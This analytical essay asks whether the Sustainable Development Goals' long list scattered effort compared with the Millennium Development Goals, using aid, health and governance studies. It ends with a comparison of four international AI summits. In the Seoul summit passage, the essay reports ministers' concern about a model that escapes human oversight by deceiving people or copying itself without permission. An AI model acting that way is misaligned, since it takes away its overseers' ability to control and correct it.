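Some countries have less room to improve. Ethiopia raised the share of people with HIV who were on treatment from 3 per cent in 2005 to 59 per cent in 2015 and 83 per cent in 2022. That counts as a slowdown, from 5.6 percentage points a year to 3.4, though few people would call it a failure. *Achieving the Millennium Development Goals*, a paper on how to measure countries' efforts, proposes correcting for this, because each further gain takes more effort as a country nears its limit.

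Measuring child mortality in percentages removes only part of the problem. McArthur and Rasmussen note that basic vaccination might cut a death rate of 200 per 1,000 births by a fifth, while the same proportional cut from 10 to 8 probably requires advanced care for newborns. This could explain a slowdown in countries where few children die. It is a less convincing explanation for the poorest countries, where many children still die of pneumonia, diarrhoea and malaria, which doctors know how to prevent or treat.

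To separate the effect of the list from all this, researchers would need a comparison group, but no country kept the eight goals after 2015, because every UN member moved to the SDGs at the same time. Friedman could compare the MDGs' subjects with others that were not on the list, but the SDGs cover so much that few comparable subjects are left outside them.

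## Did the longer list change where money and attention went?

Budgets and plans are a more direct test of the longer list than child deaths, because donors and governments decide them. If the longer list scattered effort, the MDGs' subjects should have lost some of their share of aid after 2015, and governments should have spread their attention over more goals. Researchers have found little sign of either. Aid did shift away from the MDGs' subjects, but the shift began around 2006, when the list still had eight goals.

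### Focus faded while the list was short

Sethi and colleagues classified $1.5 trillion of aid that 78 donors committed between 2000 and 2013 according to the SDG each project would have served. They matched fourteen of the seventeen SDGs to at least one MDG and treated the other three (industry and infrastructure, inequality, and peace and justice) as new. If the MDGs influenced where donors sent aid, aid for the fourteen matched goals should have grown faster than aid for the three new ones.

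From 2000 to 2005, aid to the fourteen grew by 76 per cent and aid to the three by 41 per cent. From 2006 to 2013, aid to the fourteen grew by only 7 per cent, while aid to the three grew by 37 per cent. Comparing single years can mislead if one of them was unusual, but the shift is even sharper in the three-year averages that the researchers give when discussing the rich countries on the OECD committee. By that measure, aid to the fourteen fell by 17 per cent in the later years and aid to the three rose by 17 per cent.

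The fourteen include energy, cities and oceans, which the MDGs barely covered, so these figures do not show that the MDGs' core subjects lost momentum. Health aid is a narrower test. According to *Evolution and patterns of global health financing 1995–2014*, it grew by 4.6 per cent a year in the 1990s and by 11.3 per cent a year from 2000 to 2009, with the fastest growth for malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS. From 2010 to 2016 it grew by only 1.8 per cent a year, and spending on HIV/AIDS shrank. The slowdown began five years before governments adopted the SDGs, about when the fall in child deaths began to slow.

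Even at their height, the MDGs covered only part of what donors cared about. The largest heading in American aid from 2000 to 2013 was peace, justice and institutions, which no MDG covered. It received $83 billion of $265 billion, compared with $64 billion for health. The World Bank committed almost three times as much to the same heading as to education. The MDGs may have had more influence on priorities within a subject. Sethi and colleagues cite an estimate that the share of aid going to primary schooling, which had a goal, quadrupled between 2000 and 2008, while secondary schooling attracted no similar attention.

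### The same pattern with more money

In *Financing Agenda 2030* (AidData, 2023), Burgess, Custer and Custer compare the last six years of the MDGs (2010 to 2015) with the first six of the SDGs (2016 to 2021). They could not rely on donors' own labels, because donors only began recording which SDG a project served in 2018. *Classifying and Tracking International Aid Contribution Towards SDGs* (2025) reports that many labels are missing even after that.

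The lab therefore trained software to do the labelling. A team of 36 student assistants had spent two years reading project descriptions and matching them to SDG targets by hand, producing 104,000 training examples. The software then labelled 2.7 million projects in the OECD's aid database, and the researchers added up what donors had paid towards each goal, adjusted for inflation. They counted payments, whereas the 2017 study counted commitments. They also included loans and private giving that do not qualify as official aid.

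The software labels each project from its description alone. A project counts towards gender equality only if that was an explicit aim, and a project with a vague description may match no goal. In both periods, about a quarter of the money matched none. Some of it paid for refugee relief, which the SDGs do not cover. Some went to Afghan projects whose details the United States and Germany removed after the fall of Kabul to protect local partners. Since the same software labelled both periods, changes over time are more reliable than the size of any one share.

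The table gives the shares of SDG-linked money for six goals. The partnership figures are conversions from dollar totals.

| Goal | 2010–2015 | 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Health | 14% | 16% |
| 16 Peace, justice and institutions | 13% | 11% |
| 8 Growth and jobs | 10% | 12% |
| 17 Global partnership | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 5 Gender equality | 1% | 1.4% |
| 10 Inequality | 0.2% | 0.6% |

Hunger and poverty also gained a little, while education, industry and cities lost some ground. Climate, land and oceans each stayed below 2 per cent.

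Being added to the list did not generally bring a subject more money. Before 2013, the combined share of the three goals that had no MDG had been rising. After they joined the list, two of them (peace and industry) lost share, while inequality's share grew from almost nothing. Water and sanitation went from a target under the environment goal to a goal of its own, and its share fell by a quarter of a percentage point. Poverty's share grew even though it went from one goal in eight to one in seventeen.

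The pandemic explains some of these gains. Donors spent $96 billion on health in 2020 and 2021, about $40 billion above the previous trend. Before the pandemic, from 2016 to 2019, health received roughly 14 per cent of SDG-linked money, the same share as under the MDGs. Spending on poverty was also almost $16 billion above its trend during the pandemic. These older priorities therefore probably held their share after 2015 rather than increased it.

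They held their share of a larger budget, as total payments were 35 per cent higher in the second period. Even peace, justice and institutions, whose share fell by two percentage points, received about $144 billion, up from $129 billion.

These figures also show a shift in priorities during COVID-19, with no comparable shift after the adoption of the seventeen goals. In 2020 health spending was 77 per cent above its trend. Over two years, energy received $12 billion less than expected and cities $5.5 billion less.

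### Adopters and detachers

Stable totals could hide increases by some donors and decreases by others. AidData therefore checked whether each of the 89 donors that reported in both periods had increased its SDG-linked spending, and whether that spending had risen as a share of the donor's total.

| SDG-linked spending | Share of donor's total rose | Share of donor's total fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | 33 donors (37%), including Japan, France and the Gates Foundation | 34 donors (38%), including Germany, Britain and Canada |
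| Fell | 7 donors (8%), including the Netherlands and Spain | 15 donors (17%), including the United States and Denmark |

The researchers call the 33 donors in the top left "adopters" and the 15 in the bottom right "detachers". These names imply more about motive than spending figures can show. All the adopters had written the SDGs into their policies, but so had Denmark, which built its aid strategy on the goals and then spent $1.1 billion less on them and $1.4 billion more on other things. Because the goals cover so much, a donor could also become an adopter by expanding what it already did. The Asian Development Bank is an adopter, though the energy strategies behind much of its lending date from the MDG years. For ten of the seventeen goals, the largest donor was the same before and after 2015.

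The long list also did not stop donors from specialising. Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, and the Gates Foundation devoted a growing share of their money to the SDGs while concentrating on a few of them. France, Japan and the European Union also increased their share but spread the money widely.

Two findings suggest that something did change. The first is that funding shifted away from the poorest countries. In 2010 low-income countries received $1.54 of SDG-linked money for every dollar that went to lower-middle-income countries, and by 2021 they received $1.05. The shift has accelerated since 2015, which fits The Economist's warning that the new goals would betray the world's poorest people. But the money going to low-income countries still grew by 15 per cent over the period, and the longer list may not be why it grew more slowly. The figures include loans on near-commercial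 terms, which the poorest countries can rarely afford, so a rise in such lending would produce the same shift.

The other concerns universities. The SDGs call for more scholarships for students from developing countries, but do not ask donors to support universities in those countries. Heleta, Cochrane and Al-Mannai (2025), in *The Impact of the SDGs on Donors’ Choices*, studied aid to higher education over the first seven years of the goals. They found that donor governments had expanded scholarships and cut aid to local higher education, and they say the SDGs had a "fundamental impact" on that choice. This is the clearest case of a single target changing where money went. The target may have worked partly because it suited donors, whose own universities receive the scholarship students and their fees.

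### What governments picked from the list

Governments report on the SDGs in Voluntary National Reviews, which they write themselves and present at the UN. The UN Committee for Development Policy's *2020 Voluntary National Reviews (VNRs) Reports* counts how many of that year's 45 reviews mention each goal, and every goal appears in at least 33 and at most 44. The gaps are in the specific targets under the goals. Governments wrote least about environmental targets, support for the least developed countries, and giving developing countries more say in international institutions.

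Mentioning a goal takes a government almost no effort, so the goals it puts first are more informative. For *Cherry-picking the Sustainable Development Goals* (2020), Oana Forestier and Rakhyun Kim coded the reviews of 19 countries at different income levels to identify each government's priorities. Goal 1, on poverty, and Goal 8, on growth and jobs, were by far the most common choices. GlobalGoals, the research project behind the study, adds in its summary, *Research shows national governments cherry picking SDGs* (2020), that this was true regardless of income.

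To find out why, Forestier and Kim studied Bhutan and Vietnam. In both, the favoured goals matched aims national leaders had long held. International organisations had more influence later, over which projects went ahead, because they had money and authority. Two countries are too few to show that the other seventeen countries chose in the same way, but the explanation is plausible, since reducing poverty and increasing growth were the usual aims of development policy long before 2015.

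The study is good evidence that governments implement the goals selectively, but not that the longer list caused this. It has no equivalent for the MDG years, so it cannot show whether governments became more selective when they had more goals to choose from. Poverty was one of the two goals governments picked most, although critics had feared it would get lost among seventeen. Selective implementation threatens the newer subjects, especially the environment.

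A government's budget is a stricter test of the goals' influence than its report to the UN, and the goals have influenced budgets even less. *Sustainable development goals and indicators*, which draws on interviews in nine countries, calls budgeting by the SDGs "still in its infancy". Most of the nine either added a passage on the goals to their budget documents or mapped existing spending against them. Mapping shows which goal a road or a clinic serves, but the government may have planned to build it anyway.

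### Links between organisations

Defenders of the longer list had hoped it would bring together people working on poverty, growth and the environment. Bogers, Biermann and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The impact of the Sustainable Development Goals on a network of 276 international organizations*. They wrote a program that collected more than 1.5 million links among the organisations' websites from 2012 to 2019, four years on either side of the goals' launch. They then compared how often organisations linked to others working on the same subject with how often they linked to those working on different subjects.

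Organisations had become more likely to link to others in their own field. A body working on poverty, for example, was now more likely to link to another poverty body than to one working on climate change. These silos grew stronger around both the seventeen goals and the three broader areas of social, economic and environmental work, but weakened within the UN. In Utrecht University's *SDGs have strengthened silos in network of international organisations*, Bogers suggests that the goals may have had their intended effect within the UN.

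Links are useful evidence because they are public, researchers can count them the same way for every organisation and year, and they show which others an organisation considers worth pointing its readers to. But they don't measure money or staff. A link may reflect a joint programme or mere courtesy, and two organisations can work together closely without linking to each other. The study also has no comparison group, so silos might have grown without the SDGs, or grown more. Bogers calls links only one way to measure the problem and adds that silos are not always bad, since it makes sense to deal with others in the same field.

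The result is mildly reassuring about dilution. An organisation that had scattered its efforts over seventeen subjects would probably have linked more widely, but most linked less widely. Other work on international organisations suggests the same. *The SDGs as integrating force in global governance?* reports that a substantial group of them never took up the goals and that some chose the ones that best fitted their own interests. *Sustainable Development Goals fail to advance policy integration* bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of the website texts of 159 organisations.

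There are exceptions inside the UN. Utrecht University's *Do international organizations steer others towards sustainable development?* reports on a study of the UN's five regional commissions, which promote economic and social cooperation in different parts of the world. The study found that the commissions had broadened their scope and taken on more activities. To tell whether this was the integration the goals' supporters wanted or the scattering their critics feared, researchers would need to know whether the commissions did their older work less well as a result.

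### Scattered effort or little change?

The broadest evidence comes from a review that 61 scholars published in 2022, covering more than 3,000 studies from 2016 to April 2021. They looked for changes in how people talked about development, in laws and policies, and in institutions, such as new committees or departments. They mostly found changes in how people talked. Some governments had set up new bodies to carry out the goals, but the scholars found little evidence that any, apart from some local authorities, had moved substantial sums because of them. Paraguay's government never merged the SDGs with its national development plan for 2030, which dates from 2014, a year before the SDGs.

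The review has the same weaknesses as the studies it covers. Many of them credited the goals with any policy that moved closer to them after 2015, whether or not the goals were the reason. That method should exaggerate the effect of the SDGs, which makes it more striking that the scholars found so little. *Research frontiers on the governance of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2024) describes the resulting political change as only incremental and widely varied between countries.

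Later work has not overturned this. CORDIS's *Global Governance through Goals?*, the EU's summary of a research project that ran until the end of 2024, again reports "only limited steering effects". The project's researchers found that many organisations invoke the goals to justify what they already do. However, the evidence is not fully independent, because the studies of national reviews, web links and website texts all came from this project, and some of its members led the 2022 review. AidData's figures therefore matter more, because a different team reached a similar conclusion by tracking where money went.

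Hickmann, Senit and Sun (2026) give a somewhat more favourable account in *Is goal-setting an effective strategy for global sustainability governance?*, their introduction to seven new studies. They see the goals becoming established in the policies of many countries, cities and companies, though very unevenly. They also describe a backlash, most visible in the United States under the second Trump administration and in Argentina.

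Meanwhile, donors have made much larger changes for other reasons. *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030* estimates that health aid fell in 2025 to its lowest level in 15 years, as the United States and others cut their budgets. According to a 2026 report covered in Devex's *Europe still leads on SDGs, but progress is stalled*, higher defence spending and cuts to development budgets have drawn European governments away from the goals. These cuts reduced aid for health, one of the oldest priorities on the list, and neither source attributes them to the number of goals.

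The evidence suggests that the longer list is more likely to have changed little than to have scattered effort. Health kept its share of the money until the pandemic and then gained, although critics had said that new subjects would drain money from old ones. The new subjects gained little from the place on the list that defenders had said they needed. From 2016 to 2021, for example, donors spent $1.4 billion in total on protecting the oceans, against an estimated need of $175 billion a year.

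The older subjects kept their shares, but critics can still argue that they would have gained from a new short list in 2015. A renewed set of eight goals might have brought back the rapid growth in health aid of the early 2000s. If so, the longer list deprived the poor of an opportunity that spending figures cannot show. But health aid grew slowly from 2010 to 2015, even though donors already had a short list and its deadline was approaching, which weakens this argument.

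## Was the length of the list to blame?

Length is one of several possible reasons why the SDGs have achieved less than governments promised. Other possible reasons are that the goals have no legal force, brought little new money, have weak reviews and vague wording, and face hostile politics. Some of these may explain why the goals have had little effect without explaining why progress on child deaths and other old priorities slowed. Something that changed around 2015 or shortly before must have caused that slowdown, but several of these weaknesses were just as true of the MDGs.

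### Five rival explanations

The SDGs rest on voluntary commitments. Faude and Taggart (2025), in *The Sustainable Development Goals at 10*, argue that this has let powerful governments and organisations choose whichever arrangements suit them. Aid donors, for example, have sidestepped promises to let the countries they help set their own priorities. But the MDGs were voluntary too. If they drew their influence from being simple and numerical, as the Center for Global Development (2014) argued, a long list does more harm to voluntary goals than it would to a treaty, which still applies when ministers forget about it.

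Reviews of SDG progress are also weak. In *A theory of change approach to enhance the post-2030 sustainable development agenda* (2026), Allen, Malekpour and colleagues call the Voluntary National Reviews superficial and note that governments have no duty to review their progress. Governments present these reviews at the UN's High-level Political Forum, which cannot hold anyone to account. When member states reviewed the forum in 2024, they agreed only "the bare minimum" of changes, according to Beisheim and Fritzsche. Yet the MDGs had no regular review of this kind, as von Haaren and Berger point out in *What Do the 2015 SDG Negotiations Teach Us for a Beyond-2030 Framework?* (2026). Weak review therefore can't explain a slowdown after 2015.

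A longer list does make review harder. Each year the forum examines the partnership goal and four of the other sixteen, so it needs four years to review them all. At that pace, it could have covered the MDGs in two years.

Money is a stronger candidate, because its supply did change. Growth in health aid slowed from 2010, and poor countries' debt payments rose. The SDGs' backers had expected billions in public aid to attract trillions in private investment, but Faude and Taggart report that investors showed little interest. At the 2026 forum, Chile's delegate put the yearly shortfall at almost $4 trillion, according to IISD's *High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development (HLPF 2026)* (2026). That is about 23 times all the official aid given in 2025. In *SDGs at a Crossroads*, Lukšić, a former prime minister of Montenegro, argues that such estimates are probably too high because the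 goals overlap and technology keeps getting cheaper.

Martens (2026), in *The global sustainability agenda on the defensive*, links the shortage to the negotiations, in which governments weakened the means-of-implementation targets so much that they impose almost no specific duties. Some observers consider this the main reason for the lack of progress.

The effects of vague wording are hard to separate from those of length, because the same bargaining produced both. Governments often kept a disputed subject on the list by softening the text. Allen and colleagues think all governments could accept the SDGs partly because the goals did not prescribe policies. A shorter list might have had sharper targets, but the MDGs' environmental targets were vague even though that list was shorter.

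The most open hostility has come from the United States. On 4 March 2025 the General Assembly voted on a resolution for an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence. The resolution also reaffirmed the 2030 Agenda, which contains the SDGs. The American representative, Edward Heartney, said his country "rejects and denounces" the goals and would no longer reaffirm them as a matter of course (Besheer, 2025, *At UN, Trump's domestic policies enter international arena*). Global News' *U.S. rejects 2030 UN goals on ending poverty, tackling climate change* describes this as one of the first renunciations by any country, if not the first. The resolution passed by 162 votes to 3, with the United States, Argentina and Israel voting against.

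The United States did not object to the number of goals. Heartney said that "globalist endeavors" like the SDGs had lost at the ballot box. The United Nations' *General Assembly Holds 58th Plenary Meeting* reports that the US delegation also complained of "soft global governance" that was inconsistent with American sovereignty. A list of eight goals could have met the same objection, and US officials had refused to support one of the eight MDGs.

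The rejection also came long after progress had slowed, and few governments have joined it. IISD (2026) reports that more than 170 countries backed UN resolutions on sustainable development in 2025, and only the United States and Argentina consistently opposed them. Elsewhere, governments have lost interest more quietly. Martens notes that in 2021 Germany's governing parties called the SDGs the guiding concept for their policies, but the 2025 coalition agreement does not mention them.

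### When a longer list should matter

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Effort spent on one task leaves less for the others, so a worker who is paid for measured results neglects the unmeasured tasks. If a school pays teachers by test scores, for instance, they may spend more time on test practice and less on what the tests miss. When the unmeasured work is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

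An invented example shows what this implies for a list of goals. A health ministry has 60 staff and four tasks: vaccination, nutrition, clean water and mental health. It divides its staff in proportion to the value it places on each task. It values all four equally, so each gets 15 people. A donor then offers a reward for vaccination that triples its value to the ministry. Vaccination now gets 30 people and the other three get 10 each. Later, the donor extends the same reward to the other three tasks, which triples their value too, so each task goes back to 15 people. Vaccination loses half its staff, although the reward for it has not changed.

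With no rewards, the ministry assigns 15 people to each task regardless of how many tasks are on the list. A weak reward has a small effect. If being the only task on the list raises the value of vaccination by 10 per cent, vaccination gets about 16 people and loses one when the other tasks are added. In this example, lengthening the list can remove only the extra staff that vaccination gained from being listed alone.

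The UN pays governments nothing for meeting either set of goals, so the model predicts that the length of the list will matter little unless somebody else rewards them. Donors may have done so under the MDGs. Kenny notes that the share of all aid going to sub-Saharan Africa, where the goals were hardest to meet, rose from less than 20 per cent in 2001 to nearly 35 per cent in 2006. He takes this as evidence that the goals made at least a marginal difference to aid. If the short list brought only a small reward, its supporters had little to lose when a longer list replaced it in 2015, which fits the small changes in aid shares since then.

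In the model, the ministry already knows its tasks and what each is worth. But a list may also draw a minister's attention to a neglected problem, and a long list could do that less well even if no reward were involved.

Governments can also shorten the list themselves. In an article for the World Economic Forum, Lomborg predicted that leaders would do this the day after the 2015 summit, because they could not work on 169 targets at once. Burundi told the 2026 forum that it had picked five "transformative" targets to build into its plans. But Allen and colleagues find that government strategies for the SDGs have generally lacked priorities, so Burundi may be unusual.

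### HIV and the environment

HIV treatment spread faster after 2015, and new infections fell faster, even though HIV was now part of one target among 169. HIV programmes also had their own funders, which did not depend on how many goals the UN had. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which started work in 2002, asks governments for new pledges every three years. The US Congress funds the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), which George W. Bush launched in 2003. Lukšić credits recent gains in health to "sustained and targeted financing" of this kind, and adds that clinics and laboratories built to fight HIV, tuberculosis and malaria later supported routine care in many poor countries.

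Funding alone does not explain why treatment sped up, since aid for HIV shrank between 2010 and 2016. Medical advice also changed in September 2015, the month governments adopted the SDGs, when the World Health Organization began to recommend treatment for everyone with HIV. It had previously advised most patients to wait until their immune systems had weakened to a certain point. HIV campaigners also had their own short list of targets. The UN's AIDS programme wanted 90 per cent of people with HIV to know their status by 2020, 90 per cent of those to be on treatment, and 90 per cent of those on treatment to have the virus under control.

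Progress on tuberculosis and malaria, the Global Fund's other two diseases, did not change significantly after 2015. So progress did not slow on any of the fund's three diseases, but it did on maternal mortality, sanitation and primary schooling. This rough comparison suggests that a dedicated funder protects a subject on a long list. Child mortality is a partial exception, because progress slowed despite Gavi, the vaccine fund. However, vaccines prevent only some of the causes of child deaths.

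That protection is now weaker. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid. It soon exempted HIV treatment, but much of the prevention work PEPFAR had funded stopped. In November donors pledged about $11.3 billion to the Global Fund, which had asked for $18 billion. Martens cites an OECD forecast that total aid will fall by another 5.8 per cent in 2026, after the record drop of 2025. In July 2026 UN officials still counted lower HIV infections among the SDGs' successes, but they measure progress from 2015, so a recent reversal might not show up yet. The cuts will be a useful test because the money has fallen while the list has stayed the same, so if progress on HIV now stalls, the list's length cannot be the reason.

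The environment is the opposite case, since it had its own goal on the short list and gained little. Von Haaren and Berger point out that three of that goal's four targets had no numbers, which is slightly harsh because the target on slums did mention 100 million people, and that two were only vaguely about environmental sustainability. The SDGs gave the environment several goals and more precise targets, but it still received little of donors' money. A scientist quoted by Oxford's Environmental Change Institute says the climate and biodiversity goals "keep getting left behind". The environment did poorly on both lists, so length is unlikely to be the main cause.

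However, HIV and the environment are extreme cases. HIV had enough support to do well on a list of any length, and the environment had too little to do well on either list. A longer list may have done more harm to subjects with moderate support, such as sanitation, whose supporters had no large fund and relied more on its place among a few global priorities.

### How to isolate the effect of length

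A fairer test would compare how progress changed after 2015 for subjects on both lists and for subjects added that year. Suppose progress on the old subjects fell from 4 to 2 per cent a year, while progress on the new ones fell from 3 to 2. Both groups lost one percentage point, perhaps because of the pandemic. The old subjects lost a further point, which could be the effect of sharing the list. Researchers would then repeat the comparison among subjects whose funding had changed by the same amount, to see whether funding explains the further loss.

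| Explanation | Subjects on both lists | Subjects new in 2015 | With funding held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Slow down after 2015 | Speed up, or slow down less | Old subjects still do worse |
| Money | Slow down where funding falls | Slow down where funding falls | No difference between old and new |
| No legal force, weak review | No change in 2015, as the MDGs had the same weaknesses | No change in 2015 | No difference between old and new |
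| Vague wording | Vague targets do worse than precise ones | Vague targets do worse than precise ones | Wording matters, not age |
| Hostile politics | Slow down mainly from 2025 | Slow down mainly from 2025 | Smaller slowdown, if politics works through aid cuts |
| Goals have little effect | Earlier trend continues | Earlier trend continues | No difference between old and new |

The available data are not good enough for this test. Only five of the new subjects have usable trends, and many others have no earlier figures for comparison because countries started collecting them only once the subject was on the list. In 2016, at least half of countries regularly produced data for 35 per cent of the SDG indicators. IISD reports that this share had reached 69 per cent by 2025, which will help future comparisons but does not fill the gaps for the MDG years.

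The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to the list's length. Governments did not choose the new subjects at random, and some, such as electricity, may have been added because they already had momentum. In the old subjects, countries had often made the easiest gains by 2015.

Holding funding constant would also hide any effect the longer list had by causing donors to move money away from child health. The comparison would measure only the list's effects through attention or precision. Researchers would need to run the test with and without holding funding constant, and the available estimates of funding by goal are rough.

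### What should replace the goals in 2030?

Formal talks on what follows the SDGs begin in September 2027, when world leaders meet for a summit on the goals. Governments agreed to this timetable in the 2024 Pact for the Future (Bonaccorsi and Wagner, 2025). The German research institute IDOS (2026) reports that European development agencies and scientists, along with countries such as Japan, have started most of the discussions so far, and that China has not yet taken an active part.

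Most participants blame poor implementation more than length. Allen and colleagues used statements in the 2030 Agenda to set out how the goals were supposed to work. Governments would adopt the goals, turn them into national strategies and thereby mobilise money and people, while reviews corrected mistakes. They judged the main weakness to be the step from strategies to mobilising money and people. Only one of the ten shortcomings they list is about the breadth of the targets, and under the same heading they complain that AI, culture and countries' effects on one another are missing. Their list is an expert judgement and does not measure how much each shortcoming mattered.

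The simplest proposal is to keep the goals and give governments more time. In *Extending the Sustainable Development Goals to 2050*, Fuso Nerini, Mazzucato and colleagues (2024) want the world to redouble its efforts instead of abandoning the goals. Martens describes a version that runs to 2045, the UN's hundredth anniversary, and deletes only the targets governments have met. An extension avoids new negotiations, where Allen and colleagues fear governments could weaken what they agreed in 2015. For *Forus Post-2030 Vision Paper*, a study for a network of civil society organisations, Batrinu, Blomqvist and Mace (2026) interviewed about a dozen experts and concluded that an extension with modest changes was the most likely outcome.

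Some people would still like a shorter list. Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation told Batrinu and colleagues that she would halve the targets and indicators, using fifteen years of evidence to see which ones had an effect and which ones nobody looked at. This would give negotiators a rule for choosing, which they lacked in 2014. Lukšić considers returning to a few MDG-style priorities, which might appeal to donors who want measurable results, but he calls this "a major step back" because the goals would no longer be a shared framework for all countries. He prefers to extend the SDGs with fewer targets.

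Neither of them calls for dropping a specific goal, and Batrinu and colleagues find it hard to imagine governments removing any, since the wide range of subjects was a central compromise in 2015. The lack of such proposals is weak evidence that the list's length did no harm, because people may believe the list is too long but see no point in saying so.

Pressure to add goals continues. Martens mentions campaigns for an eighteenth goal on outer space and another on free media, and AI regulation is also a candidate. Brazil has already adopted its own "SDG 18" on racial equality, and Azerbaijan has one on clearing landmines. Allen and colleagues warn that new goals would face the same obstacles as the old ones and make the list even harder to use.

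Clustering the goals is a way to simplify the list without cutting it. *Six Transformations to achieve the Sustainable Development Goals* (Sachs, Schmidt-Traub and colleagues, 2019) grouped the work under six headings, meant to be few, easy to communicate and matched to how governments are organised. The 2026 report from Sachs's network, SDSN, again recommends six: education, health, energy and industry, food and nature, cities, and digital technology. UN-appointed scientists have a different six. These groupings are meant to help governments find actions that serve several goals at once. They could face the same objection as Ban's headings did in 2015, because gender equality and peace have their own goals but no heading in SDSN's version.

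The last group of proposals would strengthen the goals instead of changing their number. In the Mail & Guardian's *The world needs a new bargain* (2026), Daryl Swanepoel, who runs a South African research institute, argues that African governments are unlikely to support greater ambition without firmer commitments on finance, debt and representation. He wants fewer new promises, and he wants the goals and the means to achieve them settled in the same negotiations. According to Martens, some representatives of developing countries go further and want a binding treaty on the right to development. UNDP's *Beyond 2030* (2026) also calls for verifiable commitments, and treats the choice between extending, revising and replacing the goals as secondary.

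Other researchers have proposed replacing the forum with a more powerful UN commission. Allen and colleagues think this could make governments more accountable but would do little to influence businesses, and they expect many governments to resist closer UN oversight. Some already showed resistance at the close of the 2026 forum, when Iran's delegate repeated that the 2030 Agenda is voluntary and Paraguay's delegate said the reviews are voluntary too.

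## Have international AI agendas widened in the same way?

International AI agendas have also widened, but host governments chose most of the new themes, whereas the SDGs grew out of an open negotiation. Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. The first focused on the safety of the most advanced AI, but at the fourth, safety was part of one theme out of seven. The first summit's declaration mentions catastrophic harm, and those of the last two do not. Since September 2026 governments have taken up that risk again, mostly in meetings outside the summit series.

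### The four declarations

| Summit | Stated themes | Who took part or signed | Catastrophic risk in the final text | Main commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 (AI Safety Summit) | Safety of the most advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional | Support for a research network on AI safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 (AI Seoul Summit) | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Leaders: none. Ministers: "severe risks" from weapons and from AI that evades human oversight | Safety promises from 16 companies; a network of safety institutes; a plan to define risk thresholds |
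| Paris, February 2025 (AI Action Summit) | Access, trustworthy AI, innovation, work, sustainability, international governance | Participants from over 100 countries; 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed | None | A platform for public-interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 (AI Impact Summit) | Skills, social empowerment, trust, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources, economic growth | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund endorsed it | None | Voluntary frameworks and platforms |

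*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) covers much more than catastrophic risk, the subject the summit is known for. In it, governments list human rights, bias, privacy and transparency among the problems that need attention, and affirm that all of them are "critically important". They also mention the SDGs and support for developing countries. Only their plan for further work is narrow. It concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models, and consists of building a shared scientific understanding of the risks and developing national policies such as safety testing.

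The United States and China both joined this declaration, which remains the only one of the four to mention catastrophic harm. A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on the second day. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of working together on testing.

South Korea and Britain chaired the next summit together, in Seoul, and added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda. The Seoul texts contain more on safety than the Bletchley text, so new themes do not automatically weaken old ones. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) reproduces both the leaders' declaration and a longer statement by ministers. Six of the 13 paragraphs that ministers devoted to the three themes are about safety.

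Those paragraphs are also more precise. At Bletchley, governments wrote about misuse and "issues of control" in general terms. In Seoul, ministers described a model that helps a non-state group make chemical or biological weapons, and a model that escapes human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds at which such risks become severe without added safeguards, and wanted proposals ready for the Paris summit.

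In Seoul, sixteen companies, including China's Zhipu AI, each promised to publish a plan for handling severe risks, and not to develop or release a model if the company could not keep the risks below thresholds it chose itself. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reports that the leaders also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. None of this was binding, but these are the most specific safety commitments to come out of any of the four summits, and governments obtained them while the agenda was widening.

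Safety became a marginal topic at the Paris summit. The summit's statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has six priorities. One is to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", where "safe" is the fifth of seven adjectives. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only "note" the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to "information integrity", such as false content.

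The Paris statement mentions neither the thresholds for severe risk nor the international scientific report on AI safety, both of which ministers had scheduled for the summit. Governments had commissioned the report at Bletchley, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led it. Ministers in Seoul had looked forward to the final version, which came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit. The Paris signatories did, however, support a new scientific panel at the UN.

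The space went to subjects that had received less attention before. For the first time at one of these summits, governments discussed AI's energy use, and they welcomed an observatory to track it. They also planned a network of similar bodies to study AI's effects on jobs. Founding members launched a platform to pay for AI projects in the public interest and to help countries with little AI capacity.

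Britain and the United States, which had both signed at Bletchley and Seoul, refused to sign in Paris, for different reasons (signatories listed in Business Standard, 2025). The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned against excessive regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a missed opportunity and wanted more urgency about the risks.

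Nolan (2026) notes in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that New Delhi was the fourth summit and the first in the Global South. Seven working groups prepared it, one for each theme, and the group on trusted AI was responsible for safety. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) has a short section on trusted AI, in which governments recognise the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration.

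The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Governments "take note of" a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful AI projects and a set of principles for retraining workers, but they promise no money and set no dates or numerical targets. The declaration is therefore weak on all seven themes, including those developing countries cared about most. These countries did not get firmer promises on anything else when catastrophic risk was removed from the text.

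It did coincide with a much longer list of signatories. The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations. A government that objects to AI regulation has little reason to refuse a text that contains none, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much governments agreed on.

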